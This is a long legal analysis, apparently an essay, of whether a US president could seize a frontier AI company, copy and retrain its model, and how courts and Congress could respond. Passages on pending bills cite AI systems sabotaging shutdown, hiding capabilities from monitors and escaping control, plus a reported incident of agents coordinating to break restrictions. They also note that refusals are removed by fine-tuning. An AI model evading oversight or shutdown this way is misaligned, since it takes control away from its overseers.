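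This reply is convincing for weapons. FIRE's example is a model that identifies targets, chooses weapons and launches missiles without human involvement. There are very good reasons to oppose such a system, but launching a missile is conduct rather than speech. The reply is less convincing if the military wants written judgments, such as a report on which protesters are dangerous, and it fails if officials want a model with different political opinions. Hegseth weakened it in February by promising to move to a "more patriotic" service, because people don't normally require a tool to be patriotic.

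Rozenshtein calls the First Amendment question "genuinely unsettled". A court would probably treat a demand for a targeting function as a purchase of equipment, but a demand for politically loyal answers as compelled speech. Most of what the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic was closer to the targeting function.

### When the government asked Apple to write software

The government made the same argument in 2016 after a terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California, killed 14 people. The FBI had one attacker's locked iPhone. On February 16 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would let investigators guess the passcode without the phone erasing its data.

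Apple (2016) objected that writing a new operating system involves many expressive choices. It had designed its existing system to protect privacy, and now it would have to write code that reflected the government's view and digitally sign it as its own. Apple argued that the government's theory would let officials make an artist paint a poster as long as the poster served a lawful purpose. The U.S. government (2016) replied that Apple could express whatever it liked in the code "so long as the software functions", and that nobody outside the company would ever see it. The job would take at most ten employees and four weeks.

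No court decided who was right, because the FBI got into the phone with outside help. On March 29, Magistrate Judge Pym's (2016) *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order* withdrew the earlier order and dismissed the remaining motions as moot.

A month earlier, Magistrate Judge James Orenstein had refused to make Apple help in a separate New York case about a drug suspect's iPhone, *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc* (2016). In both cases the government relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which judges use to fill gaps in the law, for example by ordering a bystander to help carry out a search warrant. Orders under the act must be "agreeable to the usages and principles of law".

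Orenstein accepted that the order would help the court enforce its warrant. But Congress had considered giving investigators this power and had not done so, and he did not think a court could use a gap-filling law to grant it.

Orenstein would also have refused as a matter of discretion. Apple had nothing to do with the drug crimes, and the government had not proved that it needed Apple's help. The government had treated the burden on Apple as a question of cost, but Orenstein thought that forcing a company to act against its values was a burden too. He asked whether a court could make a drug manufacturer supply drugs for lethal injections despite its objection to capital punishment, and the government never answered directly. The government appealed, but someone then supplied the passcode, and a district judge dismissed the application as moot in April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation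 Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc*.

The president would have a stronger legal case under the Defense Production Act, whether or not it covers retraining, because Congress wrote it to make companies do work for the government. Orenstein objected mainly that Congress had withheld the power, and his other tests apply only to the All Writs Act. But the test order would require more of the AI company than was asked of Apple. Apple could have kept its unlocking software and limited it to one phone, while the AI company would lose control of a general-purpose model that officials could use for years.

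The Defense Production Act cannot override the First Amendment, but a court could decide a case about forced retraining on the statute alone. *Code Speak* (2018) urges judges in disputes over compelled code to rule on statutory grounds where they can. A judge who doubted that forced retraining was constitutional could read the Act narrowly and rule for the company without deciding whether training is speech.

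### Resigning from a seized company

The Thirteenth Amendment, ratified in 1865, bans slavery and "involuntary servitude" except as punishment for a crime. The Supreme Court relied on it in 1911 to strike down an Alabama law that effectively made it a crime to quit a job after taking an advance on wages. Justice Jackson, who later wrote the influential opinion in the steel case, explained in *Pollock v. Williams* (1944) that workers' main defense against bad conditions is the right to change employers.

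Employees keep their right to quit when the government takes possession of a company. A federal manager could tell engineers what to work on and fire those who refused, but could not stop any of them from leaving.

Ordinary employment law leads to the same result. Most American employees can leave at any time without giving a reason. Even if an engineer had signed a contract for a fixed term, a court might award the employer damages but would not order the engineer back to work. California courts also refuse to enforce most agreements not to join a competitor, so a researcher there could leave a seized company and immediately join a rival. The researcher would probably lose unvested stock and would still have to keep the company's trade secrets, and deleting the model weights before leaving would be a crime.

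A coordinated walkout is riskier. In November 1946 coal miners defied a court order by striking while the government was running their mines. The Supreme Court upheld contempt findings against the union and its leader, and treated the miners as government employees for purposes of the case. Officials might therefore call it a strike if 200 researchers resigned on the same morning and offered to return once the restrictions were restored. But the seizure of the mines, unlike the test order, rested on a statute. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 also bars courts from making an individual employee work without consent.

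Foreign researchers are less free to quit in practice. jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier lab, notes that many staff hold work visas and that the government could speed up or tighten renewals to steer them toward companies it favors. Someone on an H-1B visa who quits usually has 60 days to find another sponsor or leave the country.

### What conscription could change

In 1918 the Supreme Court held that a military draft is not involuntary servitude. Truman tried to use this exception in May 1946, when workers went on strike at railroads under government control. He asked Congress for power to draft the strikers into the Army. The House agreed the same day by 306 to 13, but the strike had already been settled, and the Senate rejected the draft provision 70 to 13.

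A president could not draft AI researchers without Congress, because the power to induct people lapsed in 1973. If Congress restored that power without other changes, the draft would cover mainly men in their late teens and early twenties. Many senior researchers are older, and others are women or hold temporary visas. Congress could write a broader law, as it did in 1950 with a special draft for doctors. An engineer who objected only to autonomous weapons would probably not qualify as a conscientious objector, since the exemption is for people who oppose all wars.

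A drafted engineer would be a soldier and could go to prison for disobeying an order to retrain the model. Drafting people into civilian jobs would be harder to defend. President Roosevelt asked for a national service law during the Second World War, but Congress never passed one, so the courts never had to decide whether such a law would violate the Thirteenth Amendment.

The draft could make researchers come to work, but it couldn't make them try. A sergeant can check whether a trench is deep enough, but officials would struggle to tell whether a researcher's training run failed because of bad luck or quiet resistance.

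### How much of the value walks out

jhallard argues that this problem could defeat a takeover. Labs have no reliable recipe for a leading model, so they depend heavily on their staff's tacit knowledge. Many of the best researchers are already rich and care more about the mission than about another million dollars, so better pay might not keep them. jhallard imagines people first working fewer late nights, then a few senior researchers leaving within a month, and then reorganizations that slow down the whole company.

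That scenario is fiction, but some evidence supports it. Meta hired leading researchers from rivals with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, yet jhallard placed it behind the top American labs in early 2026. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety disagreements and built one of its main competitors. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. A federal manager might not give in so easily, but would also have trouble running a company whose staff had left.

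Other evidence suggests that know-how is less of an obstacle. Several labs have reached the frontier with different teams, and xAI did so within about two years of its founding, so more than one company has the necessary knowledge. A government could hire people who agreed with its aims. jhallard also concedes that staff may lose their leverage as labs automate research. AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies. If a lab came to depend on 15 executives instead of 200 researchers, officials could control it much more easily.

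The need for staff also depends on what the government wants to do with the model:

| Government's aim | Are the weights and computing power enough? | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Run the existing model on military systems | Mostly | A small engineering team, which could come from elsewhere |
| Stop it from refusing certain requests | Probably | A few people who know how to fine-tune models |
| Make it reliable at a new task, such as choosing targets | No | Specialists in training and testing, for months |
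| Build the next leading model | No | A large research team that works well together |

The second aim is easier to achieve than the company might hope. Hobbyists already remove refusals from models with public weights, using only modest additional training. Officials who had copied the weights might therefore be able to carry out a crude version of part (c) even after every researcher had resigned. They would be less sure that the altered model was safe or accurate, which matters a great deal if it is choosing targets.

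A seized model would also become outdated quickly. jhallard expects it to fall behind the best commercial systems within a quarter, though the military often values reliability over the newest technology. An older model could sort documents for years, but a lag of a few months could be serious in cyber conflict. If the president wanted to stay ahead of China, he would need to keep the researchers, and neither the test order nor existing law could force them to stay.

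## What courts could stop, and how quickly

The owners of a seized company would need a court order to get it back, though its engineers can quit without one. The steel companies waited eight weeks for their order, which would be far too long for a company trying to keep its model weights secret.

### Who could sue, and where

The company would sue in a federal district court, where federal trials are held. It could file in Washington, D.C., where the officials work, or in the place where they carried out the order, probably California. The choice matters because each place has its own appeals court. In 2026, judges in California and Washington, D.C. reached opposite results on the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic, partly because the cases involved different statutes.

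Companies would sue the officials who carry out the order, because courts have been very reluctant since 1867 to issue an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) against a president. In the 1952 steel case, the government argued that an injunction against Commerce Secretary Sawyer was really an injunction against President Truman. Judge David Pine, the trial judge, answered that Truman was not a defendant and that courts may stop an officer who acts without legal authority, an answer companies still rely on.

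The company would mainly claim that officials exceeded their authority. Since the test order cites no statute, this would be a constitutional claim like the steel companies'. A president could make the case harder for the company by citing even a weak statute, because the Supreme Court held in 1994 that a president who misuses a power Congress left to his discretion does not necessarily violate the Constitution. In 2025, in a dispute over nuclear waste, the Court compared one type of claim that an agency had exceeded its statutory powers to a "Hail Mary pass". The company would therefore also sue the agencies involved under the Administrative Procedure Act.

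A company challenging a seizure would probably give its free-speech claim lower priority. Legal Theory Blog's *Lee on Constitutional Rights for Frontier AI Companies* (2026) summarizes an essay by the law professor Thomas Lee, who does not want courts to turn AI companies' disputes with the military into constitutional cases. But he thinks procurement statutes protect contractors well, so he doubts the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic. A seizure is a far greater intrusion than a lost contract, but a judge who shares Lee's view would be more comfortable ruling on the government's legal authority than on the company's free-speech claim.

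The cloud company could sue over its data centers, and engineers could sue if officials threatened to punish them for leaving. Customers and shareholders would have more trouble suing, because their losses would result from the company's losses.

Under part (b) of the test order, a federal manager might tell the company's lawyers to drop the case, a problem the steel companies did not have. The board of directors would still exist, and a judge would very probably let it sue, but it would need outside lawyers and money that the manager did not control.

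### The tests for an emergency order

A temporary restraining order lasts up to 14 days, and a judge with a good reason can extend it for another 14. A judge can grant one before the other side has even responded if the harm would otherwise come first. A preliminary injunction can last until the case ends. For either, the company has to address four points:

- Likely success: it will probably win the case.
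- Irreparable harm: without the order, it will suffer harm that money could not later repair.
- Balance of hardships: the order would spare the company more harm than it would cause the government.
- Public interest: the order would not harm the public.

When the government is the defendant, judges usually treat the last two as one question.

An order can therefore be illegal and still survive the first hearing. On the morning after Truman's seizure, Judge Alexander Holtzoff refused to restrain Sawyer, partly because the companies' own presidents were still running the mills. He wrote that the companies could ask again if the government displaced them. That reasoning would help the AI company, because the test order displaces its managers immediately. Holtzoff also assumed that the companies could recover their losses in a later lawsuit, which is harder to assume when officials are copying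 a trade secret.

### Why an offer of payment can defeat an injunction

The company could instead accept the loss of its property and sue for compensation under the Tucker Act in the Court of Federal Claims. Under the act, that court can issue only money judgments, as the Federal Circuit repeated in *Lawson v. United States* (2026). Yale Journal on Regulation's *D.C. Circuit Review—Reviewed* adds that the court cannot give the early relief that a district court can in disputes over canceled grants.

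| | Suit to stop the seizure | Suit for payment |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Court of Federal Claims |
| Main argument | Officials had no authority | The government took property and owes for it |
| What the company can win | Its offices, weights and data centers back | Money |
| Earliest useful order | Within days | Usually after years |

Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, imagines the government taking all 100 million shares of a company at $2 each. Shareholders might challenge the price in court, but the government would already control the company for $200 million. A suit for payment over the test order would have the same weakness.

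The company usually cannot sue to get its business back and sue for its losses at the same time. A federal statute bars the Court of Federal Claims from hearing a claim for losses while the same plaintiff has a case based on substantially the same facts pending in another court. A company that wanted its business back would normally finish that suit first.

The government would argue that the right to payment makes an injunction unnecessary, and it has good precedents. In 1912 the German arms maker Krupp wanted to stop the US Army from using its patents. Chief Justice Edward White wrote that Krupp could no longer get an injunction, because Congress had since let patent owners sue for compensation. In 1932 the Supreme Court refused to halt a federal flood-control project for a landowner who could claim payment instead.

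*Monsanto* is the worst precedent for an AI company, because the data in that case were trade secrets, as model weights are. A lower court had blocked the Environmental Protection Agency from using and disclosing the data. The Supreme Court reversed that order because Monsanto could seek compensation under the Tucker Act for any taking.

More recently, in *Department of Education v. California* (2025), the Supreme Court suspended an order that had kept teacher-training grants flowing. Five justices reasoned that the recipients could keep their programs running with other money and recover the grants later. An AI company's case would be different because it would want its property back rather than a payment. But if the company had told investors that it could survive a six-month seizure, the government would cite that statement to argue against immediate relief.

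The company's best answer is that *Monsanto* concerned takings "duly authorized by law". In that case, Congress had told the agency to use and disclose the data, and only payment was in dispute, whereas nobody has authorized the test order.

The steel companies faced the same argument about payment. The government told Judge Holtzoff that the companies could recover compensation if the seizure was lawful and damages if it was not, and he accepted this. Judge Pine disagreed, holding that an unauthorized seizure created no implied promise to pay, and that the statute allowing suits against the government for wrongful acts excluded claims over officials who were carrying out a regulation, even an invalid one.

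The Supreme Court agreed that the companies did not have to wait for compensation. Justice Black reasoned that earlier cases cast doubt on whether owners could recover for an unlawful taking, and that the damage to a working business would be "difficult, if not incapable, of measurement".

The 2024 ruling for landlords over the eviction ban has weakened Black's first reason. That helps an owner who wants money, but also a government that wants to avoid an injunction. The Federal Circuit left the ruling in place in *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2025), where one judge wrote that the question would linger until the Supreme Court resolved it. The Justice Department later gave up trying to reverse the ruling, according to the National Apartment Association's *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry’s Moratorium Lawsuit Win*.

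Black's point about measurement applies even more strongly to AI companies. A steel mill at least had a record of profits, but estimates of the value of controlling an AI company for six months can differ by tens of billions of dollars.

### Eight weeks in 1952

The steel companies' lawyers were at a judge's door less than half an hour after Truman finished announcing the seizure on television and radio.

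| Date in 1952 | Days since the order | Event |
|---|---|---|
| April 8 | 0 | Truman announces the seizure at 10:30 p.m. |
| April 9 | 1 | Holtzoff hears the companies and refuses a restraining order |
| April 24 | 16 | Pine begins his hearing |
| April 29 | 21 | Pine rules the seizure illegal |
| April 30 | 22 | Pine issues the injunction, and the appeals court suspends it the same day |
| May 3 | 25 | The Supreme Court agrees to hear the case |
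| May 12 | 34 | The Supreme Court hears argument |
| June 2 | 55 | The companies win, and the government returns the mills that afternoon |

This was unusually fast for a case that went through three courts, but the government still held the mills for 33 days after a judge ordered it to stop.

The appeals court voted five to four for a stay, which suspended the injunction. In *Sawyer v. United States Steel Co. And Nine Other Cases*, Edgerton, Prettyman and colleagues (1952) relied on sworn statements from defense officials that continued steel production was vital to national security. They also reasoned that although the companies might lose money, the government had conceded that it would have to pay them. A modern appeals court could use the same two reasons to let officials keep an AI company while the case continued.

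When the Supreme Court took the steel companies' case, it gave them some protection by barring the government from changing the steelworkers' pay and conditions until it ruled. A judge who was not ready to end an AI seizure could similarly let officials stay in the building but forbid them to retrain the model or move its weights.

### The same calendar for an AI company

Suppose the president signs the test order at 6 p.m. on a Monday and the model is a two-terabyte file. Copying the file over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 27 minutes.

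| Time | Officials | Company and courts |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 6 p.m. | Enter the offices and data centers | Lawyers start writing the complaint |
| Monday, 9 p.m. | Find a working account and start copying | Lawyers ask for an emergency hearing |
| Monday, 9:30 p.m. | Have a complete copy | No judge has ruled |
| Tuesday | Move the copy to a military network | A judge hears both sides |
| Wednesday | Assign staff to the retraining | The judge issues a restraining order |
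| Friday | Ask an appeals court for a stay | The company opposes it |
| Weeks 3 to 5 | Defend the seizure in full | The judge rules on a preliminary injunction |
| Weeks 6 to 10 | Appeal to the Supreme Court if they have lost | The justices decide whether to step in |

Most courts would be slower. In the teacher-training case, eight states sued on March 6, 2025, and got a restraining order four days later. Anthropic waited 17 days for its first injunction.

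If the company had limited outgoing transfers to 100 megabits per second, copying the same file would take about 44 hours, and Wednesday's restraining order might arrive before the copying finished. Officials who controlled the data center could try to remove the limit or carry out the storage drives, but they would need someone who knew the system.

The company could also sue before the president signed the order. Courts require an injury that is real and imminent, so a hint from an official would not be enough. An ultimatum with a date, like the one Hegseth gave Anthropic, would be much better evidence. Even then, a judge might hesitate to forbid a seizure that the president had not yet ordered.

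### Getting a copy back

Judges have ordered the government to return data. Investigators looking into steroid use in baseball took many players' drug-test records from a testing company's computers, although their warrant covered only ten players. In 2010, a federal appeals court upheld orders to return the other records. By then, the press had reported some of the players' names.

A judge could order officials to stop using all copies of the model weights, list everyone who had received one, delete the copies and swear that they had done so. A neutral expert could inspect the government's systems, perhaps using a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, to check whether a file is an exact copy of the company's model. But retraining the model even slightly would change the hash, and checking hashes could not rule out copies on drives the expert had not inspected.

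Access logs would help more. They might show that 2 terabytes left a data center at 9 p.m. on Monday and where the data went. To trace the data further, the expert would have to rely on government records, which might be on classified networks that only people with a security clearance may use.

A deletion order would therefore work best against uses that are hard to hide. The Pentagon could hardly give the model to a dozen contractors without someone noticing, and a contractor would not want to be caught with it. The order would do much less to stop a single intelligence unit from secretly keeping a copy. It would also come too late if officials had already used the model's answers to train another model, because the new model might contain none of the company's weights.

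Part (c) is easier to stop because substantial retraining is slow. Even if a judge never recovered the copy, an injunction that returned the data centers and restored the managers' authority would leave the government with an aging model.

### National security and secret evidence

The modern four-part test comes from a 2008 case about the Navy's use of sonar in training off California. Environmental groups had obtained limits on the sonar because it could harm whales. The Supreme Court lifted the limits the Navy had challenged, giving great weight to senior officers' statements about what the training required. Officials defending the test order would file similar statements about China, cyberattacks or an operation already under way.

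This deference matters most when a judge weighs hardships. It should matter less to the question of authority, because generals have no special knowledge of whether Congress passed a law. Pine made that distinction. He accepted for the sake of argument that a steel strike would be disastrous, but thought it would harm the public less than a ruling that recognized unlimited presidential power. The next day, the appeals court gave the military's evidence more weight.

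The government could also show a judge classified evidence that the company's lawyers may not see. The lawyers would struggle to rebut, for example, a secret report that foreign agents had infiltrated the company. In some cases the government can withhold evidence altogether under the state secrets privilege, and a judge may dismiss a lawsuit that cannot be tried fairly without it.

A careful judge can often avoid relying on the secret material. When the Supreme Court upheld the law requiring the sale of TikTok in January 2025, it relied on the public record and not on the classified evidence the government had filed. A judge could do the same with the test order, since its text shows that it has no statute behind it. If officials claimed an emergency instead, they would have to prove it. Under the Civil War steamer case, which the appeals judges quoted in 1952, an officer who takes property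 is excused only if the emergency is "fully proved".

### Relief for the company that sues

Some judges used to block presidential policies nationwide, even for people who had not sued. In *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025), a case about an order restricting birthright citizenship, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that federal courts probably lack the power to issue these universal injunctions. Judges may still give complete relief to each plaintiff with a right to sue.

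*CASA* would therefore do little to limit the relief available to the company named in the test order. The judge could order officials to leave the offices, return the data centers and stop using the weights. The opinion also notes that an injunction limited to the parties can apply outside the judge's district, so a judge in California could give orders about a data center in Virginia.

*CASA* would matter more if the president seized four AI companies and only one sued. The other three would have to bring their own cases or join the first. The cloud company should also sue in its own name, even though it would benefit indirectly from an order to vacate the building. Several thousand employees could bring a class action, in which a few people represent a large group with the same claim. *CASA* still allows class actions, but a judge has to approve the group, which takes time.

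### Whether a credible threat is enough

If courts are this slow, a president might not care whether a seizure is legal. Rozenshtein and Baker both thought a threat under the Defense Production Act could work without a court victory. A company may well settle right away if it expects to lose its model weights on the first night.

The steel case suggests that the law still affects who gives in. On May 3, 1952, the companies and the union reached a tentative wage deal at the White House, but the executives backed out when they heard that the Supreme Court would take their case. After Truman lost, the government started placing direct orders for steel so that he could use the 1948 law on military orders, whose conditions he had not met in April. In July newspapers reported that he was about to seize the mills again, this time with a much stronger legal basis, and the companies settled within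 a week. They had also been promised a higher price for steel, but the threat of seizure probably helped persuade them, and it was more credible because a court might have upheld the seizure.

Companies do sue, as Anthropic did within ten days, even though the government was still a possible customer. Its valuation then rose sharply, which makes it harder to argue that suing a president ruins a company. Lee cites the same rise as a reason to doubt that Anthropic lost anything.

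Officials would face some personal legal risk, though less than they once did. In 1851 the Supreme Court upheld a judgment against an Army officer who had seized a trader's goods during the war with Mexico. Today a federal statute makes the government the defendant in most such suits, and the Court has almost eliminated personal claims against federal officials for violating the Constitution. The larger risk is contempt of court, because an official who ignores an injunction can be fined or jailed. A presidential pardon probably cannot lift penalties that a judge imposes to force compliance.

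Contractors face a greater legal risk. The Supreme Court protected a government contractor from liability in 1940 because Congress had validly authorized its work. A firm that helped retrain a seized model under an order without statutory authority could not count on that protection. Federal trade secrets law exempts only "otherwise lawful activity" by the government, so the AI company might sue the contractor for using its weights.

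The cloud company would have the same worry. The emergency powers act and the Defense Production Act both protect businesses that obey orders issued under them, but the test order cites neither. The company's lawyers would probably refuse to hand over a customer's files until they saw a law or a court order. Officials could still force their way into the data center, but without the company's engineers they might not get a usable copy of the weights on the first night.

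## What Congress could authorize or forbid

The test order is weak mainly because no law authorizes it. If Congress passed such a law, the president's power would fall in Justice Jackson's strongest category, and contractors could help without fear of obeying an unlawful order. Congress could also forbid a takeover.

### How a statute would change the test order

Suppose a new law let the president take possession of an AI developer's offices, model weights and rented data centers for 90 days after a serious AI incident. Nobody would need to argue about whether weights are "articles", and clear words would satisfy the major questions doctrine. The company could claim that Congress had given away too much of its lawmaking power, but the Supreme Court has not struck down a federal statute for that reason since 1935. The company would have to rely on its constitutional rights instead:

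- Compensation: Congress could write a payment formula, as it did for the railroads. But the Supreme Court held in 1893 that courts decide whether a payment is just, so a formula based on past profits would not be final if it gave a fast-growing AI company nothing.
- Speech: the company could still call the retraining in part (c) compelled expression. It would face a harder fight, because judges give weight to Congress's judgment on security, as the Supreme Court did when it upheld the law requiring the sale of TikTok.
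- Due process: officials normally owe an owner notice and a hearing before they take property, but in an emergency the hearing can come later. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that Chicago could destroy rotten food first and let the owner sue afterwards. An AI company would answer that a later hearing cannot make a copied model secret again.
- Punishment without trial: the Constitution prohibits bills of attainder, laws that punish a particular person or group without a trial. A statute that named one AI company would invite this objection, though a federal appeals court rejected it when TikTok raised it in 2024.

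Even with a statute, the president could not make engineers stay under part (b), unless Congress drafted them.

Congress could forbid takeovers with a very short law providing that no official may take possession of model weights except under a named statute. The test order would then fall into Jackson's lowest category. The president could veto such a bill, so Congress might add a ban on spending money for a seizure to a funding bill that the president needed to sign.

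### A bill that mentions nationalization

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on September 29, 2025. The bill would create a testing program in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its tasks would include developing options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", if superintelligence "seems likely to arise". The Energy Department could only propose nationalization, and Congress would have to pass another law to carry it out.

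The bill's immediate powers would require developers to hand over their code, training data and model weights on request. They could not release a covered model without complying, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day. The bill neither limits what the department may do with the weights nor promises secrecy. A company that complied might later be in Monsanto's weaker position, with no guarantee of confidentiality to support a claim for compensation. The bill would leave every company in private hands, but it could give a federal department copies of all the leading models.

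The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill has no special provision for court review, so a developer would probably sue under the Administrative Procedure Act. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* listed no action on the bill after it was introduced and referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on the same day.

### A power to shut systems down

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on July 23, 2026, that would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system. The secretary would first consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) requires more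 than a danger, because the secretary must find that a "covered incident" has already occurred outside testing. Any of these would count:

- Someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
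- The system escapes control, which includes pursuing a goal that its "developer or operator" did not intend.

The last category is broad. If a military model refused an order because its developer had trained it to, an aggressive secretary might call the refusal a loss of control. The developer would reply that it had intended the refusal. Under the bill, a proportionate order "may include" a shutdown and similar steps, which also leaves some room for a secretary to demand changes to the model. A court would probably resist that reading, but Congress could rule it out by adding one sentence.

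A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. The request would fail if the secretary did not answer within five days. The company could petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule. The D.C. Circuit took more than six months to decide Anthropic's case, and a company whose main product was switched off for that long could lose most of its customers.

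The bill would require the company to preserve its weights. Because the company would keep them, the government would also be less likely to owe compensation than after a seizure. During the Second World War, the government closed gold mines so that miners would move to more urgent work. In 1958 the Supreme Court held that this was not a taking, because the government had not occupied or used the mines.

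In August 2026, Rep. Ted Lieu urged Congress to pass the "AI Kill Switch" bill that year because of unauthorized hacks by AI agents (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). As far as public reports show, neither house had passed it by early December.

### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill defines superintelligence as either a system that beats people at most mental tasks or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would permanently ban both and immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, a threshold that OpenAI's GPT-4 probably passed in 2023.

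The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The hardest part of the bill to apply is its ban on "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six traits, including the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors have said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so by their own account the bill would ban products already in use. That objection is convincing, since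 a company could break the law merely by keeping its current weights.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar, lists prison terms of up to 20 years for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. The new department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The owners might receive nothing for a destroyed model. In 1928 the Supreme Court let Virginia order people to cut down diseased cedar trees, without paying for the trees, because they threatened nearby apple orchards. A company would argue that a useful model is different from a diseased tree, and the answer would depend on how strong the evidence of danger was.

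The sponsors justified the bill partly by an incident at OpenAI. More than 1,000 AI agents got onto the internet and worked together to break their restrictions, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among the bill's endorsers, but Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

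| | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | AI Kill Switch Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Energy secretary on testing, Congress on anything further | Homeland security secretary | Congress on the ban and pause, a new department on approvals |
| Finding required | None, above 10²⁶ operations | A covered incident has occurred | None for the pause, at 10²⁵ operations or more |
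| Review | No special provision | Secretary, then the D.C. Circuit | None in the sponsors' summary |
| Effect on control | Government can demand a copy of the weights | Stops or limits a system | Stops work, then requires permission |
| Position in early December 2026 | No reported vote | No reported vote | No reported vote |

None of these bills would authorize the test order, and all three will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Senator Sanders's separate share levy would transfer ownership, but through a commission rather than a presidential seizure. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill from July, is about federal oversight of how companies develop and release models.

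Democrats will control both houses from January, which improves the prospects for new AI laws. Casar wants to start with a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (AI that designs and builds better AI) and hopes for some Republican votes. He may need many, because Trump might well veto a ban. In September, Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins.

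### The case for public control

Schneier and Sanders base their argument on economics. Frontier models cost a great deal to train and lose their value within months as newer ones appear. The best models perform similarly, which keeps prices down, and Chinese and open-source developers give away models that are only a few months behind. Schneier and Sanders therefore think OpenAI and Anthropic could fail as investments even though many people find their products useful.

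If that happened, the proposal would split each company in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory under congressional oversight. Local or regional public bodies would run the computing side as a utility, with regulated charges. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI labs. According to the proposal, public models would be more open, free of advertising influence and less wasteful, because rival companies would no longer duplicate one another's training runs.

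This plan has a legal advantage because the government could buy a failing company's assets cheaply instead of seizing them. Congress did something similar in the 1970s, when it created Conrail to take over the lines of bankrupt railroads in the Northeast. The Supreme Court allowed the takeover in 1974 because the old owners could sue for any shortfall in what they received. The government sold its Conrail shares to the public in 1987.

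But investors did not reject Anthropic when it went public in November. The proposal would also cut researchers' pay to civil service levels and let dissatisfied staff leave. By its own account, the companies' talented staff are a large part of what is worth saving, so the pay cut could undermine the plan if other private labs were still hiring.

Ackerman wants public control even if the companies prosper. He describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few "oligarchs" and calls its ownership a "sovereignty question". His main example is a draft bill, supported by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. He reads those thresholds as a company deciding how many deaths are acceptable, which is a little unfair because a threshold for blocking a model does not make smaller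 harms legal. He is more persuasive when he complains that people who never agreed to the risk have little say over it, while the companies help write the rules.

His proposed remedy is much weaker than his complaint. The Defense Production Act, which he calls a possible tool, does not transfer ownership, and Congress could not authorize him to take the companies for "$20 and bus fare" without conflicting with the Takings Clause. Even France's nationalizations of the 1980s, which a reader mentioned to him, involved large payments. France's constitutional court blocked the first version of the nationalization law partly because it paid owners too little.

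### The case against

Adam Thierer argues against public control on economic grounds in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He objects both to "hard" nationalization, meaning outright ownership, and to "soft" forms such as equity stakes and profit sharing. He says that in a market, companies find out which ideas work by trying different ones. If the government owned AI companies, officials would have to choose which firms to support, which technical approaches to develop and which uses to favor. He worries that public control would harm free speech as well as innovation, and he prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

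AI's recent history gives Thierer some support. Anthropic's founders could leave OpenAI and build a rival without asking anyone's permission. If there had been only a single public laboratory, they might have stayed in jobs they disliked or left altogether. But competition does less to control dangers to outsiders, because a customer may choose the most capable model even if an accident with it would mostly hurt other people. Thierer's general rules might deal with this, but they would have to be strict enough to slow companies down.

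Rozenshtein (2025) is more concerned about political power. He argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that human limitations constrained earlier expansions of presidential power, and that AI removes those constraints. A president who wanted to search millions of private messages to find political opponents once needed thousands of officials, some of whom would have refused, worked slowly or told a reporter. An AI system could do most of the reading with a small staff.

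On this view, a company's restriction on domestic mass surveillance partly replaces the check that reluctant officials used to provide, and part (c) of the test order would remove that restriction. But a president could create the same danger without nationalization by buying an unrestricted model from a willing company, so surveillance laws would still matter more than any one developer's terms.

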